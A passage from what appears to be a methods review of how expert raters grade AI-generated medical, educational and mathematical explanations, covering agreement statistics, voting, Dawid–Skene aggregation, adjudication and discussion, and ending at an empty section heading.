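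Agreement was low among both pathologists and clinicians. Kawai and colleagues calculated ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single rater's grade, separately for each model. The highest value was 0.138 for the pathologists and 0.226 for the clinicians. A value of 0.138 means that only about 14% of the variation in grades came from differences between the explanations.

Averaging helps as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

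- Five pathologists: 5 × 0.138 / (1 + 4 × 0.138) = 0.445
- Three clinicians: 3 × 0.226 / (1 + 2 × 0.226) = 0.467

Kawai and colleagues report 0.444 and 0.466, and the small differences are due to rounding. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take 25 pathologists or 14 clinicians, and more for the other models.

Two features of the design probably lowered these figures. Each ICC covers only 23 explanations by the same model, which may all have been of similar quality, and a narrow range of quality lowers an ICC. The scale also combines medical accuracy with writing, so two pathologists who agree about the medicine could give an explanation a 5 and a 3 because one wants it reorganized. Kawai and colleagues suspect that both medical judgment and stylistic preference contributed to the disagreement, but a single grade can't show how much each contributed.

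Pathologists and clinicians also had somewhat different preferences. Pathologists gave higher ratings than clinicians to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, one of the reasoning models. Pathologists write these reports and clinicians act on them, so a team that used only pathologists as raters might choose a model that suits clinicians less well.

### Three psychiatrists with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists graded 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, drinking and suicidal thoughts. The replies offered advice and support rather than explanations. After a 90-minute calibration session, each psychiatrist worked alone and graded every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, which makes 8,640 grades in total.

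The reliability of a single psychiatrist's grades, measured by ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". Averaging the three psychiatrists' grades raised these values to 0.223 and 0.556.

The raters disagreed about boundaries mostly because some graded more strictly than others. The boundaries grade covers how clearly a reply communicates the limits of an AI system and when it advises professional help. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies. Rater C's average was 2.13, compared with 3.54 for Rater B and 3.82 for Rater A. These figures imply that differences in strictness account for more than half of the variation in the boundaries grades.

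Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that when one rater scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. A steady gap in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose one rater gives three replies 4, 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 2, 2 and 3. They rank the replies identically, yet interval alpha is −0.36, because the two grades for each reply are further apart, on average, than two grades picked at random from all six. ICC(2,1) for the same grades is 0.14. The psychiatrists' grades also had a negative alpha and a small positive ICC, so their rankings probably agreed slightly.

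In interviews after the grading, the psychiatrists described different clinical priorities. Rater A first considered whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would encourage the person to seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure. Rater C stressed cultural context, and gave a high grade for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A gave a high grade for boundaries if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

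Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are legitimate philosophies that more calibration wouldn't reconcile, and that developers should preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them. The interviews support this, but the rubric may also have contributed to the disagreement. Its description of a 2 for boundaries combines two faults, lacking a disclaimer and overstepping into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role. A reply that recommends a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater C seems to have graded such replies on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the appropriate referral. Asking raters about the two faults separately would show how much of the disagreement comes from philosophy and how much from the rubric's wording.

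The harm grades are also hard to interpret. In the published rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. Rater C gave the highest severity grades, averaging 4.73, and so apparently saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues instead take these grades to mean that Rater C saw the most harm, and they use this as evidence that Rater C had a consistent outlook. If the psychiatrists used the scale as printed, Rater C was strict about boundaries and empathy but lenient about harm.

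The psychiatrists disagreed more than usual about some of the most dangerous situations. Jafari and colleagues measured the average distance between a grade and the mean grade for the same reply. It was 0.598 points for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, but its table gives a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Seven of the ten replies that split the psychiatrists most involved suicide or self-harm.

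Although the rubric listed eight factors, the psychiatrists probably didn't judge each one separately. Their grades for the severity of harm and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, so they hardly distinguished between the two. Rater B's grades for empathy and boundaries were also closely correlated (0.90), but Rater C's were almost uncorrelated (0.05).

### Physicians in HealthBench

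Leniency mattered far less in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of graded AI answers to health questions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between the 186 physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in their yes/no judgments. They call this share an intraclass correlation (ICC), but because it measures variance due to the physicians rather than to the answers, a low value is good, unlike the low ICCs of the pathologists and psychiatrists.

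The physicians still disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. About 94% of cases had exactly two physicians, so most of these disagreements are ties and don't show which view is more common.

Criteria differed much more in how often answers met them than in how often physicians disagreed about them. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether a physician marked an answer as passing, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. No pair of medical specialties differed significantly in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians also disagreed about as often when they judged cases in their own specialty as when they judged other cases. This last result is weak, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had graded.

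Missing information made a clearer difference to agreement. Physicians had separately sorted the health questions in 8,526 of the cases by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the health question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Real medical ambiguity only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.55, from 0.152 (0.132 / 0.868) in the first row to 0.389 (0.28 / 0.72) in the last. Real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

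This difference makes sense. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe without saying whether they are pregnant or have kidney disease. One physician may picture a healthy adult and approve a simple yes, while another thinks of the exceptions and marks the same answer unsafe. If medicine hasn't settled the question, both can easily agree that the AI should acknowledge the uncertainty. Rater B in the psychiatry study described the first problem, pointing out that two raters may imagine different people receiving the same reply.

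But the 2.55 figure doesn't show that adding context would halve the disagreement. The physicians may have judged answers to incomplete questions against different criteria, and they disagreed more often on some criteria than on others: in 30.0% of cases about whether an answer properly sought missing context, but in only 19.2% about whether it expressed an appropriate degree of uncertainty. The type of uncertainty also explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Still, showing raters the full question and any relevant background takes little effort and is the most practical improvement this analysis suggests.

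### Why leniency mattered in one study and not the other

The two studies seem to conflict. Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, sometimes by a very large margin, while the HealthBench physicians were almost equally strict. The studies differ in at least three ways that could explain this.

**The scale** is one explanation. A strict rater can lower every grade by a point on a five-point scale, whereas on a yes/no question strictness changes a judgment only when an answer is close to the borderline. But the scale can't be the whole explanation. If the psychiatrists had been asked only whether each reply deserved at least a 4 for boundaries, Rater A would have said yes to about 64% of the replies and Rater C to no more than 8%.

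The task was also different. Each HealthBench criterion describes something specific that an answer should do, whereas the psychiatrists had to apply broad ideas such as empathy and boundaries, which leave more room for personal standards. A physician may also be strict about one criterion and lenient about another, which an overall measure of leniency would miss. When Borgohain and Mariathas added this possibility to their model, it accounted for about half of the variance they had attributed to criteria, or roughly 8% of the total variance. That is over three times the share for general leniency. Rater C's unusual standard for boundaries is the same kind of difference.

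**The size of the panel** matters because one unusual person can dominate a group of three. In a panel of 186, like the physicians', Rater C's standard for boundaries would have had little effect on the results. Three raters are also too few to estimate how much psychiatrists in general differ in leniency. If leniency follows a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for its variance runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it.

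The psychiatry study therefore shows that professionals can have very different standards, but not how common this is. HealthBench gives a better idea of how much physicians differ on average when they answer narrow questions. A team with only two or three experts can't rely on that average, and should compare its raters' mean grades on each question before combining them.

Neither study can separate considered opinions from slips, because no rater graded the same text twice. Slips may well be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, an abnormality that is hard to classify. The pathologists gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

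### Agreement on correctness and on difficulty

The same experts can agree well when they judge one thing and poorly when they judge another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians grade five models' answers to 200 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for an exam. The physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge it. They also rated each question as easy, medium or hard.

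On average, two physicians agreed about the correctness of 84% of the answers, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.612. They agreed much less about difficulty, where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.208. The physicians had written guidelines but no calibration session or discussion, so practice can't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that the physicians saw the flashcard's own answer beside the models' answers. This gave them a common standard for correctness, but they had to judge difficulty from their own knowledge. Most of the ten work in neurology, while the questions cover medicine in general, so a question easy for one may be hard for a colleague with different experience.

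These were short answers to fill-in-the-blank questions, which are much easier to check than explanations. A kappa of 0.612 is therefore probably close to the best a team can expect when physicians grade explanations for correctness without practice, and many teams won't have a reference answer to show the physicians.

Allowing physicians to abstain also helped. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. Without that option, they would have had to guess, and their guesses would have looked like ordinary grades. Two physicians graded the answers to each of a further 3,600 questions. At first, 2,770 of the 18,000 answers had no majority, and another physician's vote settled 92% of those 2,770.

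### Grading sentences or whole answers

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of how the question put to raters affects their agreement. It used 100 questions from real patients, each answered separately by a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians graded each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, in a varied order. The raters and answers were the same in both formats, so neither can explain the difference in agreement.

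| Question | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Is it relevant to the patient's question? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it communicate the risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

These figures are Randolph's kappa, calculated after the researchers reduced the five grades to three. The 0.24 for risks comes from a yes/no version, so the two numbers in that row aren't directly comparable. When they turned the sentence grades into a yes/no judgment of the whole answer, agreement on risks was barely better, at 0.27.

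The results for relevance make sense because a sentence about side effects may look irrelevant on its own but be necessary in an answer about whether to change medication. Physicians can check a factual claim one sentence at a time, but they can't find a missing warning that way.

The improvement for correctness may be smaller than it looks. With three grades, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one in three, no matter how common each grade is. If two physicians each marked 95% of sentences as correct at random and divided the rest evenly between the other two grades, their Randolph's kappa would be 0.86. The physicians in this study found nearly all the sentences correct, with average scores between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. Their kappa of 0.90 therefore doesn't prove that they could recognize an incorrect sentence.

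The format also changed the grades. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged them whole and 0.99 when they judged them sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters were unfairly marking down the physicians' shorter answers, and that judging single sentences removed this bias. Alternatively, raters may have noticed important omissions in the whole answers, which they couldn't penalize when judging one true sentence at a time. The agreement scores can't show which interpretation is right.

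Grading an answer sentence by sentence took about 460 seconds, compared with 239 for grading it as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that grading only three sentences took about as long as grading the whole answer, and that the results correlated above 0.8 with those from six sentences. Grading so few sentences is risky for explanations, because if one of the eight sentences in a chain of thought contains a wrong step, a random sample of three will miss it 62.5% of the time.

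### Professional credentials and training for the task

Some of the better agreement on actual explanations comes from education. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) used language models to explain to students in online courses why another model predicted they would pass or fail. Three experts graded the same 42 explanations by answering up to eight yes/no questions about each. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.71.

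Most of these questions asked raters to compare the explanation with information they could look up. For example, raters checked whether it used the predicted result correctly and relied only on the data provided. Agreement was lower, at 0.52, on whether the explanation used the course's content and structure. The question doesn't define how much use is enough, so one expert could accept a brief mention of a weekly topic while another expected specific advice about it.

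Educators agree less when the question is broader. In Swamy (2025), *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, expert educators considered explanations from methods that estimate which facts about a student influenced a prediction. They thought the explanations were useful for deciding what to do but disagreed about which to trust.

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic way to score how closely a model's explanation follows experts' reasoning. Ten specialists in medicine, cosmology and psychology helped write lists of what a good explanation in their field should consider. One criterion for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is that being over 65 increases the risk of rapid decline. To score an explanation, a language model split it into separate claims, discarded those the data didn't support, and matched the rest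 to the criteria.

After extensive training by the specialists, six doctoral students in machine learning checked this process on 35 explanations, with two students for each one. Havaldar and colleagues describe the students' agreement as moderate to substantial, which corresponds to kappas between 0.4 and 0.8 on Landis and Koch's scale. The students checked individual steps, such as whether a claim matched a criterion, and didn't grade the explanations overall. Their agreement suggests that people without credentials in the subject can apply a specialist's list fairly consistently after training. But the study had no untrained raters for comparison, so it can't show how much the training helped.

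The table compares the panels. The coefficients differ in how they treat chance and near misses, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Raters | Text | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pathologists (Kawai and colleagues) | Explanations | Written scale | ICC(2,1) of 0.138 at best |
| Three psychiatrists (Jafari and colleagues) | Advice | Rubric and 90-minute session | ICC(2,1) of 0.087 to 0.295 |
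| Ten physicians (Philipp and colleagues) | Short answers | Written guidelines | Kappa of 0.612 for correctness |
| Three physicians per answer (Bologna and colleagues) | Whole answers | Detailed guidelines and two pilot rounds | Randolph's kappa of 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Three experts (Swamy and colleagues) | Explanations | Specific yes/no questions | Kappa of 0.71 |
| Six doctoral students (Havaldar and colleagues) | Claims from explanations | Extensive training by specialists | "Moderate-to-substantial" |

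Panels with more credentials or training did not consistently agree more. The psychiatrists had both and agreed poorly, while the ten physicians had no practice session and agreed fairly well. Raters generally agreed more when they could check a specific point against something in front of them than when they had to form an overall impression. But these panels also differed in subject, scale and type of text, and none of the studies randomly assigned some raters to receive training. Still, it makes sense for a team to improve its questions before paying for more qualified raters, although it will still need specialists to notice errors the rubric doesn't cover.

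### What agreement shows about validity

Low agreement limits how valid a single grade can be. If the errors are random, the correlation between a set of grades and the true quality of the explanations can't be higher than the square root of the grades' reliability. That limit is about 0.37 for one pathologist, whose grades have a reliability of 0.138, and about 0.67 for the average of all five, which has a reliability of 0.444. A hospital that used one pathologist's grades to choose explanations for its residents would be relying mostly on that person's preferences.

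However, a rater may be right even when agreement is low. Users may need a reminder that they are talking to an AI, in which case Rater C's grades for boundaries would be more valid than the average of all three psychiatrists' grades. Following users over time could help to settle whether they need it, but more grades from psychiatrists could show only how many share Rater C's opinion.

High agreement can also be misleading, because raters may share a source of error. The ten German physicians all saw the same reference answer, so a mistake on the flashcard could have led them all to the same wrong grade. In T-FIX, a language model drafted each list of criteria, and the specialists left about 90% of its suggestions unchanged. The suggestions may have been good, but the specialists might have produced different lists if they had written them from scratch. The students could agree even if a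 list lacked an important criterion.

Agreement is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. The experts in the education study could check whether an explanation matched the numbers it described. Those numbers came from methods that only estimate what influenced the prediction, and Swamy's thesis found that such methods give systematically different results for the same students and models. Three experts can therefore agree that an explanation reports the numbers accurately even if the numbers are wrong about what influenced the prediction.

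Sometimes nobody knows the right answer at the time of grading. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that found clinicians predict suicide only slightly better than chance, even when they assess patients themselves. If all three psychiatrists had agreed that a reply was safe for someone with suicidal thoughts, their grades would have been reliable, but the psychiatrists could still have been wrong about what that person would do next.

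## Resolving disagreement

If three raters give the 36 + 59 explanation 5, 2 and 3 for completeness, a team can calculate one grade from the three, ask another person to decide, let the raters discuss it, or keep all three grades. Averaging works well when raters make random mistakes, while discussion helps if one rater knows something that would change the others' minds.

Most experiments on these methods used tasks other than grading explanations, such as judging web pages or checking mathematical proofs. The work on proofs is the most relevant to explanations, because raters have to follow a written argument and decide where it fails.

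### Votes and averages

Suppose three raters decide whether an explanation is sound or flawed, and each has an independent 80% chance of being right. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, it is right 94.2% of the time.

These figures hold only if the raters make errors independently. If all three misjudge the same 20% of explanations, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the extra two raters don't improve accuracy. If they all misjudge the same 10% and make independent errors on the rest, with each rater still right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right about 87% of the time.

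Majority voting can be less reliable than a single rater when most raters would miss a flaw. If only 40% of raters would notice a subtle error in a medical explanation, a majority vote of three raters will catch it about 35% of the time, and a vote of five about 32%.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case of shared error in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They had Gemini 3 Pro grade 48 proofs from 0 to 7. A single attempt matched the human grade 36% of the time, and a majority vote over 16 attempts matched it 34% of the time. The 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 proofs, so there was little random error for voting to remove. One proof deserved a 0 because its opening definition was wrong, but the vote gave it a 6 because the model gave points for later steps that depended on that definition. Human raters are less alike than repeated runs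 of one model, but people who trained in the same place can also share a mistake.

For grades on a scale, the usual choices are the mean and the median. The mean is more precise if errors are random and normally distributed. If each grade's error has a standard deviation of one point, the standard deviation is 0.58 for the mean of three grades and 0.67 for the median. The median is less sensitive to one unusual grade. For grades of 4, 4 and 1, the mean is 3 and the median is 4. The median is the better summary if the 1 was a typing mistake, but it hides the most important grade if that rater was the only one to notice a fatal error.

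When raters grade different explanations, a team can correct for strictness by subtracting each rater's average grade from that rater's grades, provided it assigned the explanations at random. Otherwise, a rater who received poor explanations will look strict.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Suppose a team knows from earlier work that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first rater calls an explanation flawed and the other two call it sound. The chance of getting these three grades is:

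- 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the explanation is flawed
- 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is sound

If flawed and sound explanations are equally common, the probability that this one is flawed is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.80, so the careful rater's grade outweighs the other two. But if only 10% of explanations are flawed, the same grades give a probability of 0.31, and "sound" is the better guess.

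Teams rarely know how accurate their raters are. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They were interested in patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently.

Their model gives each rater a table of error rates instead of one accuracy figure. The entry e[k, c] is the probability that the rater chooses grade k when the true grade is c. This can describe someone who recognizes sound explanations but passes most flawed ones too. The model also estimates how common each true grade is. The steps are:

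1. Start with the share of raters who chose each grade for an explanation, and treat it as the probability that the grade is true.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each rater's error rates and how common each grade is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probabilities for every explanation, as in the example with the careful rater.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

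Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, which documents one implementation of the model, calls step 2 the M-step and step 3 the E-step. The table shows one round with three raters and five explanations, far fewer than real use requires.

| Explanation | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Starting probability of "flawed" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed | 1.00 | 0.96 |
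| 2 | Flawed | Flawed | Sound | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | Sound | Flawed | Flawed | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 4 | Sound | Sound | Flawed | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 5 | Sound | Sound | Sound | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.67 flawed explanations and 2.33 sound ones. Rater C called explanations 1, 3 and 4 flawed. Their probabilities add up to 1 + 0.67 + 0.33 = 2, so they count as 2 flawed explanations and 1 sound one. C therefore catches 2/2.67 = 75% of the flawed explanations and wrongly flags 1/2.33 = 43% of the sound ones. Rater A catches 63% and wrongly flags 14%. Explanations 2 and 3 both had two votes for "flawed", but explanation 2 now has the higher probability because one of its votes came from A.

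The model used to combine the grades assumes that each explanation has one true grade and that raters' errors are independent given that grade. If two of the three raters regularly pass explanations that are fluent but wrong, the model will tend to treat the third rater's correct objections as false alarms and give less weight to the only careful rater. Including some explanations with known flaws would help expose this problem.

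In practice, the Dawid–Skene model can be only slightly more accurate than a simple majority vote. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), crowd workers judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search, with five workers per page. The majority vote matched the judgments of assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, on 84% of pages, and the model matched them on 86%. In a larger collection of about 5,000 pages, reported in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), the figures were 79.9% for the vote and 79.8% for the model.

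One likely reason is that only about 8% of the workers in the 2020 study judged 20 pages or more, which left little data for estimating anyone's error rates. The model should be more useful for a fixed panel whose members each grade hundreds of explanations.

### Asking a further rater

A third rater who grades without seeing the first two grades provides independent evidence. On a yes/no question, the third grade decides the result, so the result is only as good as one rater's judgment of an explanation that two others have already disagreed about.

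Showing the adjudicator both raters' grades and reasons gives them more information. If a rater points out that an explanation of addition doesn't cover why the 1 moves to the tens column, the adjudicator can check this in a few seconds, which is easier than noticing the omission unaided. But the adjudicator may also accept a confident reason that is wrong, or trust the rater with the better reputation.

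Kutlu and colleagues tested a similar process in the 2020 study. One worker judged a web page and copied two or three sentences from it as a reason. Four reviewers then saw both the judgment and the reason, and confirmed or changed the judgment. The first worker was wrong on 22% of pages. Review corrected 82% of those errors and introduced no new ones.

The 82% probably describes the four reviewers' combined verdict, because it implies an accuracy of 96%, which matches the whole group's result. One worker plus one reviewer reached only 85%, with any disagreement counted as "not relevant". Five workers who gave reasons but judged independently reached 92%, below the whole group's 96%, so review was more accurate than an independent vote with the same number of judgments.

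This is encouraging for adjudication, but the reviewers saw only one judgment and one reason, whereas an adjudicator has to choose between two people who disagree. The reviewers also agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85), no doubt partly because they had all read the same judgment and reason. A team can get some of the benefits of both independent and informed grading by having the adjudicator grade the explanation blind, then read the other grades and reasons and record a separate final grade.

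### Adding raters until enough agree

Some projects keep adding raters to an item until a fixed number give the same answer. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for 3,400 step-by-step maths solutions written by language models. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics identified the first step with an error in each solution, or said there was none. In one solution, the model correctly reduces cos 568° to cos 208° but then falsely claims that cos θ equals cos (180° − θ), so the correct answer is the step containing that claim. Zheng and colleagues asked only for the first error because it is often unclear whether a later step that follows logically from a mistake counts as correct.

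Zheng and colleagues had three experts check each solution. If the three didn't all agree, a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth also checked it, until three had given the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of solutions because no three of the five experts agreed.

The first three experts agreed much more often when a solution was sound:

| Source of problems | Sound solutions | Flawed solutions |
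|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.9% | 66.7% |
| MATH (competition) | 91.9% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 80.1% | 47.8% |

These percentages cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. The first three experts agreed on about 66% of those overall, or about 46% of all the solutions if 30% were discarded. The rule also requires a lot of grading, about 5.6 gradings for every solution kept if each discarded solution used all five experts.

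The rule makes some wrong verdicts easier to reach than right ones. Experts who miss an error all give the same answer, "no error", whereas experts who notice a problem may point to different steps. If 60% of experts would find a particular error and the rest would see nothing wrong, at least three of five will say "no error" about 32% of the time, and the solution will enter the collection as sound. In fewer than 1% of cases, the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong, and Zheng and colleagues removed such solutions. They couldn't use this check on solutions with a correct final answer, even though the experts found a faulty step in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH.

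Discarding disputed items is reasonable for a test set, which needs clear answers, but it doesn't help a hospital that must decide whether to show a particular explanation to patients.

*LSR-Ben* (2026) used a written exchange instead of extra raters to resolve disagreements about its collection of solutions to logical and scientific problems. Three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution and could skip any they lacked the knowledge to judge. If they disagreed, each could accept another person's answer or explain in writing why they rejected it. The project kept answers with majority support and discarded about 15% of its material. That is half the rate in ProcessBench, but ProcessBench required three matching answers out of five, which is stricter than two out of three. The LSR-Ben raters had also seen each other's answers, so they could agree without being convinced.

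### Discussing the grades

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, used discussion to build ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs by three AI models. Five experts with experience in national olympiads or at the level of the Putnam, a university competition, graded the proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem that gave points for each main step, and the experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be good. After a calibration session, the experts used the schemes as a guide, so a valid proof by an unexpected route could still get full marks.

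More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs. Their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and they discussed their disagreements to reach a final grade. The 87.5% isn't corrected for chance, and experts could fairly easily give similar grades to proofs that clearly deserve very little. If the other 59%, roughly 257 proofs, were similar, a second expert would have differed by two points or more on about 32 of them, but there was no way to identify which ones because each had only one grader.

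Ospanov and colleagues took correct proofs of six olympiad problems and planted errors in them to lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Two experts each graded all 48 proofs in the collection alone, with the marking scheme and a correct solution on the same screen, and wrote a justification for each grade. They then reviewed their disagreements together and agreed on a single grade for each.

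Their independent grades matched exactly on 58% of the proofs and were within one point on 85%, so they had about 20 disagreements to settle, seven of them larger than a point. Cohen's weighted kappa for the independent grades, with disagreements weighted by the square of their size, was 0.76.

An agreed grade isn't necessarily more accurate than the average of the two grades it replaces. One way to check would be to compare the agreed grades with the number of points raters were meant to deduct for each planted error. For now, the better evidence comes from crowd work on questions with known answers.

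*Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowd workers debate their answers in real time over several turns. In earlier systems, a worker read one written counterargument and could then change their answer. This let a lone dissenter with a good argument win over the others, but one exchange often wasn't enough to uncover a misunderstanding. On questions about what relationship a sentence expresses, discussion over several turns raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the earlier approach. Workers in the new system were also trained in how to argue, which may account for part of the difference.

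#### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let workers conclude that a question had no agreed answer. The experiment had one fairly objective task, finding relationships in sentences, and one subjective task, spotting sarcasm. It ran in four stages:

1. Workers classified ten texts alone, marked the evidence, and predicted whether other people would agree.
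2. The software put them into groups of three with one dissenter, and each person explained their choice in a text chat.
3. They discussed the text again. Each person then privately chose a final answer, which could be "irresolvable".
4. They saw one another's final answers and said why the group had or hadn't reached agreement.

Workers with few disagreements to discuss received other texts to classify, so nobody could save time by guessing the majority's answer. Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion could improve accuracy. Whether it settled a disagreement depended on the disagreement's causes and initial strength, the amount and quality of the discussion, the task, and the text.

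The workers could choose among six reasons for a disagreement: a vague definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, and personal taste. This list is also useful for grading explanations. If only one rater noticed that step 4 uses the wrong number, a single message should settle the disagreement. If the raters disagree because nobody knows whether a patient is pregnant, discussion may not bring them any closer to an answer.

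*Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a process that adds context to ambiguous items and reserves discussion for items on which people truly disagree. Participants in a discussion also have to propose a guideline for similar cases, so one discussion can settle many items.

#### When the senior voice wins

A group can also reach agreement because its junior members give in. Psychologists use the term groupthink for people's tendency to go along with a group and suppress their doubts. If the three psychiatrists who graded chatbot replies had met to agree on their grades for boundaries, and the strictest had headed the department, the final grades might have been that person's.

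The Delphi method, a long-established procedure for consulting experts, is designed to prevent this. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, a facilitator summarizes them, and everyone can revise their estimate in the next round, without ever talking to each other directly. Schaekermann and colleagues kept the anonymity and the rounds but let workers read everything the others wrote. The workers appeared under made-up names such as "Joyful Joliot" and didn't see anyone else's final answer before giving their own.

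Schaekermann and colleagues also review earlier research on group decisions. Jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict argued more, changed their minds more often and ended up more confident. Time limits tended to reduce the number of arguments people exchanged and to polarize discussions. Confidence after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that the group got the right answer, especially if it had to agree within a time limit.

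Anonymity is hard to arrange on a small panel, because when only two experts grade the proofs, each knows who wrote the other grade. They can still grade alone first, exchange written reasons before they meet, and keep their original grades in the record. If the final grades nearly always match the senior expert's first grades, they probably reflect only that expert's opinion.

### Asking raters for their reasons

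Asking raters for a reason can make their grades more accurate, even if nobody reads the reason. In the 2020 study, Kutlu and colleagues asked some workers only to judge web pages and others to also copy out a short passage that supported their judgment. A single worker's accuracy was 65% without the passage and 80% with it. The majority judgment of five workers was 84% accurate without passages and 92% with them.

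Kutlu and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they have to justify an answer, and that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task properly. Experienced workers took only slightly longer per page when they had to give a reason (29 seconds, compared with 27). Both tasks paid the same, so workers who wanted to rush may have avoided the one that required a reason because it looked longer, and this could explain some of the improvement.

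When raters give reasons, a team can also find out who was right. In the 2018 study, Kutlu and colleagues examined 200 pages on which the majority of workers disagreed with the NIST assessors. They sided with NIST on only 51.5% of these pages. They thought NIST had made a mistake on 21.5%, and they attributed another 20% to subjective differences, such as how useful a page must be to count as relevant. A team that treats its experts' grades as correct by definition would have counted all 200 as the workers' errors.

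In an earlier pilot, the crowd workers and one of the researchers largely agreed with each other but not with the official judgments. Those judgments came without reasons, so the team never worked out why they differed, and it eventually switched to a different collection.

Comparing reasons automatically has had mixed results. Kutlu and colleagues discarded the judgments of workers whose passages didn't resemble anyone else's. This raised the majority's accuracy from 92% to 96% in the 2020 study but lowered it from 79.9% to 77.9% in the 2018 study. An unusual reason may come from a careless worker or from the only one who read to the end.

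Quoting a passage works well for faults visible in the text, such as a wrong number. It doesn't work for omissions. If an explanation of addition leaves out place value, for example, it has no sentence about place value to quote. Raters who grade completeness therefore need to write comments in their own words, and these take longer to check than quotes.

Written comments can also make a coarse grade more precise. Suppose two raters both choose "missing minor information" for the addition explanation. One says it never gives the reason for carrying, and the other says it could have used the term "place value". A language model can apply a list of deductions to these comments, say 30 points for a missing reason and 10 for a missing term, and convert the grades to 70 and 90 out of 100.

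In tests on crowd workers' grades of answers about news articles, rescaling the grades with GPT-4 brought them closer to experts' scores than assigning a fixed number to each category did. But the rescaled scores were only slightly closer than a well-chosen average for each category, and raters agreed with one another no more than before. Rescaling can show what two raters meant by the same grade, but it doesn't determine which of them was right.

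### Saving experts for contested items

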